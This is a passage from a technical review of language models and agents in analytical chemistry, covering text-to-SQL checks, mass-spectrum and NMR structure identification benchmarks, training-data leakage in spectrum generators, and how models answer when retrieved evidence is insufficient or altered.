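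Comparing the results with those of an expert's query catches most of these errors, but some wrong queries return the right rows by luck. Suppose a user asks for points with a U3 peak above 200, and the query also includes peaks of exactly 200. If the data contain no such peak, the results are identical, but the same query could return wrong rows for another battery. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) calls this "silent divergence" and tests for it by running queries on a second database that contains such edge cases.

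A chemist with a new question has no expert query to compare with, so they have to check the SQL by reading it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) notes that users struggle to find errors that way. SpectraQuery's PDF includes the SQL, and Vangara and colleagues propose a mode in which experts could edit it before the model writes an answer, though this would mainly help people who can read SQL.

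For everyone else, the system could translate the query back into plain language and let the user confirm it. In the carbon example, it would display "timesteps where the average A1g peak is higher than the average D peak", and a battery scientist could see at once that this is backwards. The system should base the translation on the SQL alone, because a model that also has the question might repeat what the user meant.

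## Identifying mass spectra with and without tools: well-documented and undocumented compounds

The peaks in SpectraQuery's database already had labels, but a chemist with an unknown compound often has only a mass spectrum, and no library may have a matching record. In November 2026, Asher and colleagues published a test of whether a language model can work out the structure in that situation. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 identified 52% of compounds that appear often in the biomedical literature, but only 2% of compounds with no linked papers. Tools that analyze peaks or check a proposed structure left the 2% figure unchanged, while programs that propose structures raised it to between 12% and 38%.

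### Fifty pairs of compounds

The compounds come from MassSpecGym's test set. Asher and colleagues used PubChem to count the PubMed records linked to each one. A documented compound has at least 100 linked records, an entry in PubMed's subject index and a common name. An undocumented compound has no linked records, no index entry and only a systematic name. Of 2,982 compounds, 1,290 had no linked records and 268 had 100 or more.

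Asher and colleagues drew 50 undocumented compounds at random and paired each with a documented one of similar precursor mass and peak count. They were also able to match the adduct (the form of the ion, such as the molecule plus a proton) in 48 pairs and the type of instrument in 41. They did not match the collision energy, which had a median of 45 electronvolts for the documented compounds and 30 for the undocumented ones.

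For each compound, Opus 5 received the peak list, the precursor mass, the instrument settings and the molecular formula. It had to return exactly five ranked structures as SMILES, with a probability for each. It had no access to the web or to a spectral library.

The experiment added tools one at a time:

- Peak annotation lists which atoms each fragment could contain, given the formula.
- Spectrum prediction simulates the spectrum of a structure that the model proposes.
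- A structure generator proposes structures directly from the spectrum. Asher and colleagues tried three: FRIGID and MS-GPT, which are public, and LSM-GEN, which belongs to their employer, Matterworks.

Unlike ChemToolAgent's scores, these show what each tool contributed. The runs with tools all used the same prompt, so they are easy to compare. The run without tools used a different prompt, so the step from no tools to peak annotation changed both the prompt and the available tools.

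### What each tool added

The table shows how often the top-ranked structure was right. For undocumented compounds, it also shows how often any of the five ranked structures was right. Each percentage is out of 50 compounds.

| Set-up | Documented, top answer | Undocumented, top answer | Undocumented, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 without tools | 52% | 2% | 2% |
| With peak annotation | 62% | 2% | 2% |
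| With spectrum prediction too | 56% | 2% | 2% |
| With both and FRIGID | 68% | 12% | 20% |
| With both and MS-GPT | 86% | 26% | 34% |
| With both and LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% | 42% |
| FRIGID alone | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| MS-GPT alone | 48% | 18% | 30% |
| LSM-GEN alone | 60% | 32% | 36% |

With peak annotation, the model identified five more documented compounds, but it missed three of those five once spectrum prediction was added. Neither score differs significantly from the score without tools. Both tools help the model test a structure it has already proposed, and for undocumented compounds it almost never proposed the right one.

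Without tools, Opus 5 often used up its token allowance before settling on an answer. It answered within the allowance for 68% of documented compounds and 46% of undocumented ones. In the other cases, the program prompted it to answer from the analysis it had already done. With LSM-GEN, Opus 5 used up the allowance on 6% of undocumented compounds, compared with 54% without tools.

The required format did not let Opus 5 abstain, so it gave five wrong structures for 49 of the 50 undocumented compounds. Its top answers had an average Tanimoto similarity of only 0.31 to the correct structures. Asher and colleagues don't report whether it gave these structures low probabilities, which would show whether a reader could have recognized them as guesses.

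### Recall or reading the spectrum

Asher and colleagues conclude that Opus 5 mostly recalled the documented compounds rather than working them out from their peaks. Many of the undocumented compounds' spectra contained enough information for a program to identify the compound when also given its formula. LSM-GEN on its own identified 16 of the 50 from the same spectra and formulas that Opus 5 received, and MS-GPT identified nine. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the undocumented compounds had less informative spectra.

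The undocumented compounds may still have been somewhat harder, since the generators did worse on them too. LSM-GEN's accuracy fell by about half, from 60% to 32%. A similar fall would have taken Opus 5 from 52% to about 28%. FRIGID had the steepest fall of the three, to a quarter of its accuracy on documented compounds. A fall that steep would have left Opus 5 at 13%, but it scored 2%, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap.

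Opus 5 may also have learned some of the spectra themselves. The PubChem pages for 31 of the 100 compounds list the main peaks of a tandem mass spectrum. Without tools, Opus 5 identified 61% of these compounds and 12% of the other 69. FRIGID and LSM-GEN each did about equally well on both groups, and MS-GPT did slightly worse on the compounds with listed spectra, so those compounds were probably not easier to identify.

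The published percentages imply that the only undocumented compound Opus 5 identified without tools was one of those with a spectrum on PubChem. Exposure to these spectra can't explain all of its identifications, because Opus 5 also identified 32% of the documented compounds that had no spectrum there. Each PubChem record also lists only five peaks, and some records are on the page of a related salt or stereoisomer. The compounds with spectra on PubChem may be better known, even among the documented ones.

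A model can also recall a compound from its molecular formula. Given C₈H₁₀N₄O₂, it can answer "caffeine" without using any peaks, because caffeine is by far the best-known compound with that formula. Asher and colleagues report no run with the formula alone, so their results don't show how many of the 26 documented compounds Opus 5 could have named without the spectrum.

A related result suggests the number could be substantial. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026), in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, examined a MassSpecGym task in which a program picks the right molecule from a list of candidates with the same formula. Taking the candidates in the order PubChem returns them, without using the spectrum, put the right one first 50% of the time. The best valid method that used the spectrum did so 40% of the time. Chemists tend to have measured spectra for common compounds, so a program can do well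 by favoring them. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing every spectrum with a constant and checking that the score drops, and the same test would work for a language model.

PubMed record counts are also only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data. Anthropic doesn't disclose Opus 5's training data, and all of the undocumented compounds are in PubChem. Some may also appear in patents or in chemistry journals that PubMed doesn't cover. If so, the real gap between familiar and unfamiliar compounds could be wider than the one in the test.

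### Coverage times ranking

With a generator attached, Opus 5 can reach the right answer in two ways. It can choose the right structure from the generator's candidates, or propose one that the generator missed. This gives

accuracy = coverage × ranking + outside

Accuracy is coverage × ranking + outside. Coverage is the share of compounds whose true structure is among the candidates, ranking is the share of those compounds for which the model puts the true structure first, and outside is the share of all compounds that the model gets right with a structure of its own. With LSM-GEN, the candidates included the true structure for 20 of 50 undocumented compounds, and Opus 5 put it first for 19 of those 20. It got no others right with a structure of its own, so accuracy was 0.40 × 0.95 + 0 = 0.38.

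The other counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Compounds and generator | Among the candidates | Of these, ranked first | Right from outside | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented, FRIGID | 6 of 50 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| Undocumented, MS-GPT | 18 of 50 | 13 | 0 | 26% |
| Undocumented, LSM-GEN | 20 of 50 | 19 | 0 | 38% |
| Documented, FRIGID | 15 of 50 | 14 | 20 | 68% |
| Documented, MS-GPT | 29 of 50 | 28 | 15 | 86% |
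| Documented, LSM-GEN | 32 of 50 | 31 | 9 | 80% |

With MS-GPT, perfect ranking would have correctly identified five more undocumented compounds, raising accuracy from 26% to 36%. Ranking could not have identified the other 32 because their structures were never among the candidates. With LSM-GEN, perfect ranking would have identified one more compound, and the structures of 30 were missing from the candidates.

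Asher and colleagues see the ranking as evidence that the model reasons about its tools' output, since it couldn't have recalled compounds that no paper describes. This may be right, but the generators alone had already ranked many of the right structures first. LSM-GEN did so for 16 undocumented compounds, and Opus 5 added three to that total. It added four with MS-GPT and three with FRIGID. None of these gains is statistically significant with only 50 compounds, although the gains on documented compounds are.

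The same arithmetic applies to any lookup. If a library has the right record for 10% of a chemist's unknowns, a model that ranks the records perfectly will identify that 10%, plus any others it can identify without the library. For obscure compounds, it can usually add almost none. The main exception here was when Opus 5 used FRIGID. The model's five answers per compound included the right structure for ten undocumented compounds, but FRIGID had proposed only six of those structures. The other four must have come from Opus 5, which may have adjusted some of FRIGID's near misses.

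For well-known compounds, the model supplies many of the correct answers itself, which can make a tool look much better than it is. With FRIGID, 20 of the 34 correct answers on documented compounds were structures that the tool had never proposed. The log would still contain a call to FRIGID before each answer. When a system's accuracy exceeds the tool's coverage, at least the difference must come from the model, so developers should measure coverage separately and test with compounds that few people have written about.

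A generated candidate is also weaker evidence than a library record. A record shows the spectrum someone measured for a known compound, while a generator only predicts which structure might fit a spectrum. Even if the model copies LSM-GEN's top candidate correctly, that result supports only a claim such as "this structure is the program's top candidate".

Cost also limits the approach. The runs with LSM-GEN cost about $1.26 per spectrum, compared with 5 cents for the generator alone, and a sample can contain thousands of spectra. Asher and colleagues suggest starting with library matching and similar searches, which other agents already carry out, then using the generator alone for most of the remaining spectra and the full agent only for the few that matter most.

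### Training-data leakage

The generators' scores are probably too high. Information about the test answers can get into a program's training data, a problem called leakage, and the program can then score well without having learned the general task. Liu and colleagues found various evaluation problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported MassSpecGym results in the benchmark's first year.

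Many generators use an encoder to predict a molecular fingerprint from the spectrum and a decoder to build a molecule from that fingerprint. Developers train both parts on extra molecules and usually remove only exact copies of the test molecules, so near copies can remain and lead the model to the correct answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the encoder's fingerprint had a similarity of only 0.61 to the correct one, but the decoder still produced the right molecule by slightly changing a near copy from the training data (similarity 0.98).

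FRIGID and MS-GPT share an encoder trained partly on simulated spectra of 457,818 PubChem molecules. According to Liu and colleagues, the encoder's developers chose molecules that closely resembled the test molecules. FRIGID's accuracy on the whole test set fell from 18.29% to 9.05% when its developers switched to an encoder without this leakage. The new encoder's training data also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the entire drop.

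Asher and colleagues trained LSM-GEN's encoder on the same simulated spectra, so the problem affects all three generators. They acknowledge that close relatives of the test compounds remain in the data, but argue that this isn't direct leakage because the simulator was trained only on MassSpecGym's training spectra. This argument doesn't address the choice of molecules, which concentrated the encoder's training on structures similar to the test answers even if the simulator was never given a test spectrum.

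Matterworks trained LSM-GEN's decoder on 50 million molecules, none with a similarity of 0.7 or more to a test molecule, while the training data for the public generators' decoders excluded only exact matches. But all of the study's authors are employees and shareholders of Matterworks, and they don't disclose LSM-GEN's design, so other researchers can't check the 38% by rebuilding it.

Because of the leakage, a chemist shouldn't expect 38% on truly new molecules. The case that Opus 5 relied on memory is still fairly safe. If a clean encoder halved LSM-GEN's score, as it did FRIGID's, the generator alone would still identify about eight undocumented compounds, compared with one for Opus 5. The documented compounds also had closer relatives in the encoder's training data, with a median similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the undocumented ones. This could explain part of the generators'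 drop on undocumented compounds. If so, the two sets of spectra were closer in difficulty than the generators' scores suggest, which would strengthen the case that Opus 5 relied on memory.

Notation can leak the answer as well. In MassSpecGym's candidate lists, the right molecule's SMILES often kept the formatting of its original source, while RDKit had rewritten all the others. A program that looked only at the formatting picked the right molecule 99.7% of the time. After Liu and colleagues rewrote all the strings the same way, its accuracy fell to 8.2%.

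### Why NMR is easier to work backward from

Language models appear to do much better with NMR. Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15 NMR problems without tools. According to Kamber's *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (2026), the model received mass data that determine the molecular formula and lists of the hydrogen and carbon NMR peaks for each problem. It had three attempts per problem and could propose up to three structures in each attempt. It found the published structure in all 24 attempts at the eight simpler molecules and in 18 of 21 attempts at the seven more complex ones.

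The difference makes chemical sense, because a chemist can work back from NMR peaks to pieces of the molecule. Take a molecule with the formula C₄H₈O₂ and three hydrogen signals:

| Position (ppm) | Hydrogens | Shape | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2 | four lines | CH₂ attached to oxygen, next to a CH₃ |
| 2.0 | 3 | one line | CH₃ next to a C=O, with no hydrogens on the neighboring atom |
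| 1.3 | 3 | three lines | CH₃ next to a CH₂ |

The pieces fit together as ethyl acetate, `CCOC(C)=O`. Its isomer methyl propanoate, `CCC(=O)OC`, has the same three signal shapes, but its CH₂ is near 2.3 and its single line is near 3.7 because that CH₃ is attached to oxygen. A model that has learned the usual positions from textbooks can work out a structure this way even for a molecule that nobody has described.

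A mass spectrum shows the masses of a molecule's fragments, which often reveal the atoms in each fragment but not how they were connected. For example, the three dihydroxybenzenes are nearly indistinguishable by mass spectrometry but easy to tell apart by carbon NMR, because their different symmetries give them two, three and four carbon signals.

### How far the NMR result goes

One limit of Anthropic's result is that the prompts for the seven complex molecules also included the structure of the reaction's starting material. This is a strong hint, because a product usually keeps much of its starting material's skeleton. Anthropic explains that without this hint, the model could reason in circles and never settle on an answer, much as Opus 5 did with mass spectra. Only the eight simpler problems test what the model can do with the formula and spectra alone.

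At least one of the four source preprints predates the model's training cutoff, although Anthropic describes them as newer than the training data and Asher and colleagues conclude that memorization can't explain the result. *Enantioselective Michael Spirocyclization of Palladium Enolates* (2025) appeared in March 2025, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7. The preprint's spirocyclic ketones were among the complex molecules, so the simpler problems are probably unaffected. The earlier date also doesn't show that the model had memorized the paper.

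The peak lists were unusually clean, since the chemists who wrote them had already identified the compounds. Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, gave Opus 4.7 raw instrument files instead, along with the formula and a Python interpreter. They compared it with their own agent, which has tools for processing NMR data and checking proposed structures. These are the top-answer scores of Opus 4.7 and of that agent running on another model, Kimi K2.6:

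| Test set | Opus 4.7 | Agent with Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching collection, mostly small molecules | 55.6% | 80.9% |
| 15 molecules also given to graduate students | 24.4% | 71.1% |
| 34 drug-like molecules | 6.9% | 20.6% |

The graduate students averaged 66.7% on their 15. Opus 4.7's scores aren't directly comparable with Kamber's, because Opus had to process the raw signals first and an answer with the wrong stereochemistry counted as wrong. Still, its scores suggest that clean peak lists and fairly simple molecules account for part of Anthropic's result.

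None of the agent's tools proposes structures, so the model had to propose every candidate itself. With mass spectra, tools that only test candidates did not help identify undocumented compounds. They may be more useful with NMR, where the model can build a plausible candidate from the peaks. But the two columns also use different models, and the choice of model matters a lot. The same agent running on GPT-5.4 identified 7.8% of the drug-like molecules, while OpenAI's Codex identified 12.7% using GPT-5.5 and none of the special tools.

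### SpecX: the same program on both kinds of spectrum

The tests of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 used different molecules as well as different spectra. Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *SpecX*. They trained the same type of neural network separately on each kind of spectrum, using about a million molecules and supplying the formula each time. They tested the networks on molecules chosen at random and on molecules whose scaffold (the core of rings and the links between them) was absent from the training data.

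| Spectrum | Random molecules | New scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen NMR | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Carbon NMR | 47.5% | 21.5% |
| Tandem mass spectrum | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| All three together | 59.0% | 29.7% |

Hydrogen NMR was about five times as accurate as mass spectrometry on random molecules and about fifteen times as accurate on new scaffolds, which supports the chemical explanation. But NMR accuracy also fell by more than half on new scaffolds. A program that reads NMR well for familiar types of molecule can still fail on an unfamiliar type, so 15 problems from four preprints are weak evidence for a general claim.

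The spectra in this comparison were simulated, which may favor NMR. Software predicts NMR peaks largely from each atom's surroundings, so simulated spectra probably follow simple rules more closely than real ones do. The mass spectra were simulated at a single collision energy, whereas a chemist can combine spectra taken at several.

Xiang and colleagues also tested the language models DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-3B. None got more than 0.8% right from one kind of NMR spectrum, or more than 1.5% from both kinds plus a mass spectrum. These results are weak evidence of how well Opus 4.7 would do, because the models are older or much smaller and didn't receive the molecular formula. Without the formula, a model has to work out which atoms the molecule contains before it can arrange them.

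## Google DeepMind's Mass Spec Skills and other agents that search spectral libraries

Opus 5 had to identify its mass spectra without a spectral library or a chemical database. Chemists normally search both, and agents can now do the same. Google DeepMind released Mass Spec Skills on November 25, 2026. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) describes the release as combining Gemini's chemical reasoning with established mass spectrometry tools.

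In a test on 100 spectra, three Gemini models each reached about 97% accuracy with Mass Spec Skills and internet access, compared with less than 4% without either. But every compound in the test had a PubChem entry, and the agents may have been able to find the test spectra in a public library. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how well the skills work on compounds that nobody has listed or measured.

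### The order of work

The user describes the task and the instrument's tolerance in ordinary language. According to a report by a Chinese technology news site, IT之家's *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026), the skills follow the steps that analytical chemists already use:

1. Search spectral libraries for a matching spectrum.
2. If there is no usable match, work out the molecular formula.
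3. Fetch candidate structures from chemical databases.
4. Compare the fragments each candidate should produce with the measured ones.
5. Report the candidates and the evidence for a chemist to check.

A chemist can also run single steps, such as removing noise from a spectrum or comparing two isomers.

The formula comes from the precise mass. Benzophenone (C₁₃H₁₀O) and bibenzyl (C₁₄H₁₄) both have a mass of about 182, but their exact masses are 182.073 and 182.110. A modern instrument can easily tell these apart. The formula is harder to determine for heavier molecules because many more candidates fit within the same relative tolerance.

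The third step matters because spectral libraries are much smaller than PubChem. IT之家 reports that libraries can label only about 5% of measured spectra on average, and about 10% of those from human samples. Many of the remaining spectra come from molecules already in a chemical database but with no reference spectrum.

A case in *Crucible* illustrates the fourth step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the spectrum of a compound with the formula C₃₂H₃₇N₇O₅. It had tools for testing candidates but no database, so it had to generate the candidates itself. It recalled dabigatran etexilate, a blood thinner with the formula C₃₄H₄₁N₇O₅, which has two carbons and four hydrogens too many.

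Dabigatran etexilate has an ethyl ester at one end and a six-carbon chain at the other. Removing the ethyl group leaves an acid with the right formula, but keeping the ester and shortening the six-carbon chain to four carbons gives the same formula. DeepSeek tested four such isomers, and the simulated fragments of all four matched the same seven of the ten measured peaks. The scoring tool gave the isomer with the shorter chain a slightly better score.

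DeepSeek overruled the tool because of a peak at 434.2205. Both molecules can lose the part that carries the acid or ester group, but the lost pieces have different masses:

| | Acid | Ester with shorter chain |
|---|---|---|
| Piece lost | C₈H₁₀N₂O₂ | C₁₀H₁₄N₂O₂ |
| Mass lost | 166.074 | 194.106 |
| Expected peak (600.293 minus the mass lost) | 434.219 | 406.187 |

The measured peak fits the acid, which was the right answer. An overall score can hide a decisive peak like this one, so a chemist checking an agent's report should look at the individual peaks as well as the score.

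DeepSeek got this far only because dabigatran etexilate is a well-known drug. It would probably have had no starting point for a compound that doesn't appear in any paper, whereas an agent with access to PubChem could have fetched candidates by formula.

### Procedure and model strength

Google DeepMind tested a lightweight model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two frontier models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. The figures come from IT之家 and EconoTimes' *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026). They give the middle row as the share of wrong answers, which is converted here to the share of right answers.

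| Condition | Flash | Argon and Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| No internet, no skills | under 4% | under 4% |
| Restricted internet access, no skills | under 25% | about 67–75% |
| Internet access and skills | about 97% | about 97% |

With internet access alone, the frontier models led Flash by more than 40 percentage points. The skills removed that lead, and Flash with the skills beat the frontier models without the skills by more than 20 points. On this test, a ready-made search procedure with suitable tools made more difference than using a stronger model.

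The frontier models could apparently work out much of the procedure themselves once they had internet access. This fits the token counts, since the skills reduced tokens per attempt by almost three quarters for Flash, by half for Argon and by almost a fifth for Carbon. Without them, Flash may have spent many of its tokens on approaches that failed.

The frontier models may also have had little room left to improve. A test on which every model scores 97% is too easy to show which is best, and Flash could fall behind again on a harder set of spectra.

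Google DeepMind's test also added all the skills at once, so its three conditions don't show whether the library search or the candidate search produced most of the gain. Asher and colleagues added tools one by one and found that only the structure generators helped with undocumented compounds.

### What was in the test

The test compounds came from the Enamine REAL MS/MS collection. REAL is the chemical supplier Enamine's catalog of compounds that it can make to order by joining stock building blocks. Few of these compounds are likely to appear in the scientific literature, so a model's training data would contain little about them.

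EconoTimes reports that Google DeepMind confirmed that all the structures had PubChem entries and left out recordings with too few useful fragments. Each model had three attempts at each spectrum, and attempts longer than an hour counted as failures. Temporary infrastructure and quota errors didn't count.

PubChem therefore contained every test compound by design. A sample of blood or soil also contains compounds that PubChem doesn't list, and some of its spectra have too few fragments to be useful. Even without those problems, 100 spectra give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 97 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%.

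A bigger uncertainty is whether the agents could look up the test spectra. The collection is on MoNA (MassBank of North America), a public library hosted by the Fiehn Lab in the US. Neumann and colleagues describe MoNA as independent of MassBank. If an agent searched MoNA and the test spectrum was still there, it would find an exact copy labeled with the compound's name in the first step and would hardly need the later steps.

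Neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 mentions whether Google DeepMind removed the test spectra from the libraries that the agents searched. The restriction on internet access may have blocked MoNA, but it would have kept the agents from finding the test spectra there only if it also applied to the runs with skills and to any copies of the library that the skills use. If the libraries contained exact copies of the test spectra, the test would fairly measure whether an agent can search a library, but not whether it can identify a listed compound that has no reference spectrum.

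### Listed compounds without a reference spectrum

Wang, Chen and Hassoun (2026) tested that second ability directly in *MS-AGG*. MS-AGG is a program, not a language model, that ranks candidate structures for a spectrum by combining the scores of several other programs. In the tests, the right structure was always among the candidates, and the researchers prevented the program from retrieving the target molecule from the reference library.

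The library is still useful when it doesn't contain the target. MS-AGG finds known molecules whose spectra resemble the unknown's and checks how similar their structures are to each candidate. It also finds known molecules that resemble each candidate and compares their spectra with the unknown's. It learns from solved examples how much weight to give each similarity score.

On MassSpecGym's lists of candidates with the same formula, the best version ranked the right structure first 47.0% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the best single program. Logistic regression, which used the same scores but was trained to score each candidate separately instead of against the others, ranked the right structure first 40.4% of the time.

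Even 47% is hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues got 50% on lists of this kind using only PubChem's order. To reduce the influence of such patterns, Wang and colleagues also tested MS-AGG on computer-generated candidates with the right formula, and it again beat the individual programs.

Given these results, 97% seems surprisingly high for a search without reference spectra. The Enamine compounds could be easier to identify. They are built from blocks, so they may break where the blocks join and reveal them, and PubChem may list few of their close isomers. Exact copies in MoNA would also explain the score.

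This difference can greatly change how many spectra an agent identifies in a real sample. Suppose a study produces 1,000 usable spectra, of which 50 have a reference spectrum, 650 come from compounds that only PubChem lists, and 300 come from compounds in no database. If the agent is right 97% of the time for all listed compounds, it correctly identifies 679 spectra. If it is right 97% of the time for compounds with a reference spectrum but 47% of the time for the other listed compounds, it correctly identifies about 354.

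A test could distinguish these cases by removing the reference spectra for half the compounds and the database entries for another group. For the second group, the right answer would be that no listed structure is well supported. A program that only ranks candidates can't give that answer, because it always ranks some candidate first.

### Combining programs that disagree

MetaboAnnotate (2026) deals with part of this problem by requiring several programs to agree. Wang and colleagues describe it as combining three programs, SIRIUS, FLARE and JESTR, that rank candidate structures in different ways. FLARE aligns peaks with pieces of the molecule, while JESTR compares embeddings of the spectrum and the structure. FLARE is better on average, but JESTR ranks the right molecule much higher for some spectra.

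One of MetaboAnnotate's methods is the Borda count, which gives each candidate points for its place in each ranking. With three candidates, first place could earn three points, second place two and third place one. Here is an invented example in which A is the right structure:

| Candidate | SIRIUS | FLARE | JESTR | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 |
| B | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
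| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

A comes first in the combined ranking even though two of the three programs ranked something else higher. Combining rankings improved the results on data from CASMI, a contest in identifying small molecules from their spectra.

If MetaboAnnotate instead required all three programs to choose the same structure, it would give no answer here and lose a correct identification, but a larger share of its answers would be right. Suppose the combined ranking answers all of 100 spectra and gets 35 right, while the programs agree on only 30 spectra and get 22 of those right. Requiring agreement cuts the share of false identifications from 65% to 27% but loses 13 correct ones. Wang and colleagues report the same trade-off for MetaboAnnotate, with fewer false discoveries but fewer spectra identified.

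Agreement among the three programs is less reassuring when the right structure isn't on the candidate list. All three may then rank the same wrong candidate first because it closely resembles the missing molecule. Programs trained on the same reference spectra can also make the same mistakes.

### Limits that better searching won't remove

According to both news reports, the skills can't use tandem mass spectra to distinguish mirror-image molecules or some closely related isomers. A chemist needs another measurement, such as retention time, NMR or ion mobility (how quickly an ion drifts through a gas). These measurements can separate mirror images only if the chemist adds something "handed", such as a chiral separation column, which holds one form back longer than the other.

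A larger library doesn't help an agent tell isomers apart if their spectra are nearly identical, and it may make the choice harder by adding a good match for each one. The agent should then report all of them, since the evidence supports the group but doesn't show which isomer is present.

For a compound that isn't in any database, the agent can suggest a formula, label the peaks and propose pieces of the structure that fit the fragments. EconoTimes describes the results as candidates for a chemist to assess, not confirmation of a new molecule. This partial answer is useful because a chemist who knows the formula and one or two pieces has far fewer structures to consider.

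### Why under 4% is not a general score for language models

The lowest score in Google DeepMind's test is far below the 52% that Opus 5 reached on documented compounds without tools, but Asher and colleagues gave Opus 5 the molecular formula and chose compounds mentioned in at least 100 papers each. The Gemini models seem to have had to find the formula themselves, since IT之家 attributes their failure to working from the peak list alone. Finding the formula is one of the tasks that the skills perform.

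In the dabigatran case, DeepSeek used the formula to determine that the drug it had recalled differed from the unknown by C₂H₄. Without the formula, it would have had only a mass of about 599.29, which matches many combinations of atoms.

The 2% that Opus 5 scored on undocumented compounds is a closer comparison, although the model had the formula there too. Both results suggest that unaided language models can rarely work out an obscure compound from its mass spectrum. They don't show whether Claude or Gemini is better at it. *How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that general-purpose models reasoning step by step failed to reach the correct structures.

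### MSAgent

In *MSAgent*, Li, Zhong and colleagues argue that chemists lose much of their time moving between separate mass spectrometry programs and interpreting the results by hand. They propose an "evidence grounded" framework in which a language model coordinates this work. This could save a lot of labor even if the agent were no better than a chemist at choosing structures. But the agent could record all its evidence and still choose the wrong isomer, so its accuracy would have to be tested on compounds whose structures chemists had already confirmed.

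## What models do when the retrieved evidence is missing, incomplete or altered

A model can search the right library with a valid query and still get a record that doesn't answer the question. It then has to answer, abstain or search again. Researchers have studied this choice mostly with general-knowledge questions and text passages, so the results may not carry over to spectra.

### Relevant records that don't settle the question

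A search can miss a compound that is in the library if the library spectrum was measured at a different collision energy. In *Evaluating the Effects of Acquisition and Search Parameters on Repository-Scale MS/MS Matching*, Keys and Gentry (2026) measured 40 metabolites at seven energies. For all 40, the spectra at the lowest and highest energies had a cosine similarity below 0.7, the default cut-off for a match in GNPS. If the library had only one of these two spectra, a search with the other would find no match above the cut-off, but this wouldn't show that the compound was missing from the library.

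The energy also affects how often a search identifies the right compound. *Creation of an Open-Access High-Resolution Tandem Mass Spectral Library* describes a test on 1,000 food toxicants in which search software correctly identified 63.4% from spectra taken at one energy and fewer at higher energies.

The best match may also belong to an isomer. *Synthesis-driven reverse metabolomics reveals 3-hydroxy N-acyl amides as gut microbial molecules* compares new reference spectra with the GNPS library. One new compound, made from a fatty acid and threonine, matched a record for the same fatty acid joined to homoserine. Threonine and homoserine are isomers that differ only in the position of one OH group, and the study's MS/MS methods couldn't distinguish the two compounds. The homoserine record is relevant, but it supports only the conclusion that the compound is one of these two.

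### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definitive answer to the question, and insufficient if the information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the web error is supposedly named after. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant to that question but insufficient to answer it.

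By this definition, two isomers' records with equal scores are insufficient to name the compound. But the definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so the benzophenone record with the mistyped melting point of 84 °C is sufficient, even though it leads to a wrong answer.

Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma 2 27B, a model from June 2024, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures are not estimates for current models. The first also appears to cover a whole data set, and the second only the questions whose retrieved text was insufficient, which may have been harder.

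Error rates were lower in a smaller test of 115 questions. People judged the context sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for the other 52. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
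| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Some context can be worse than none because it makes models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures seem to come from questions whose answers change over time, which a model without current information has good reason to decline. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident.

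Another likely reason is that an insufficient passage often contains a name of the right kind. A model that might otherwise have no compound to suggest for an unknown spectrum can suggest acetophenone if it is given acetophenone's record.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also discard many correct answers. On the larger data sets, models were right 35 to 62% of the time with insufficient context, partly because they remembered the answer and partly because the passage filled a gap in what they knew. Using both a sufficiency check and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain worked better, raising the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10%. Training a small Mistral model on examples that included "I don't know" did not help. On one data set, it abstained on 11.8% of questions before the training and at most 2.2% afterward.

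### Missing evidence and altered evidence

In August 2026, Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on the same questions with four kinds of evidence. Each question came with five passages:

- Full evidence: all five slots held passages that contained the answer.
- Degraded evidence: three slots held such passages, and two held related passages without the answer.
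- Missing evidence: all five passages were related to the question, but none contained the answer.
- Misleading evidence: one passage had a plausible false answer in place of the true one, and the other four contained no answer.

For example, one passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song. The altered version named Anne Archer instead and was otherwise identical.

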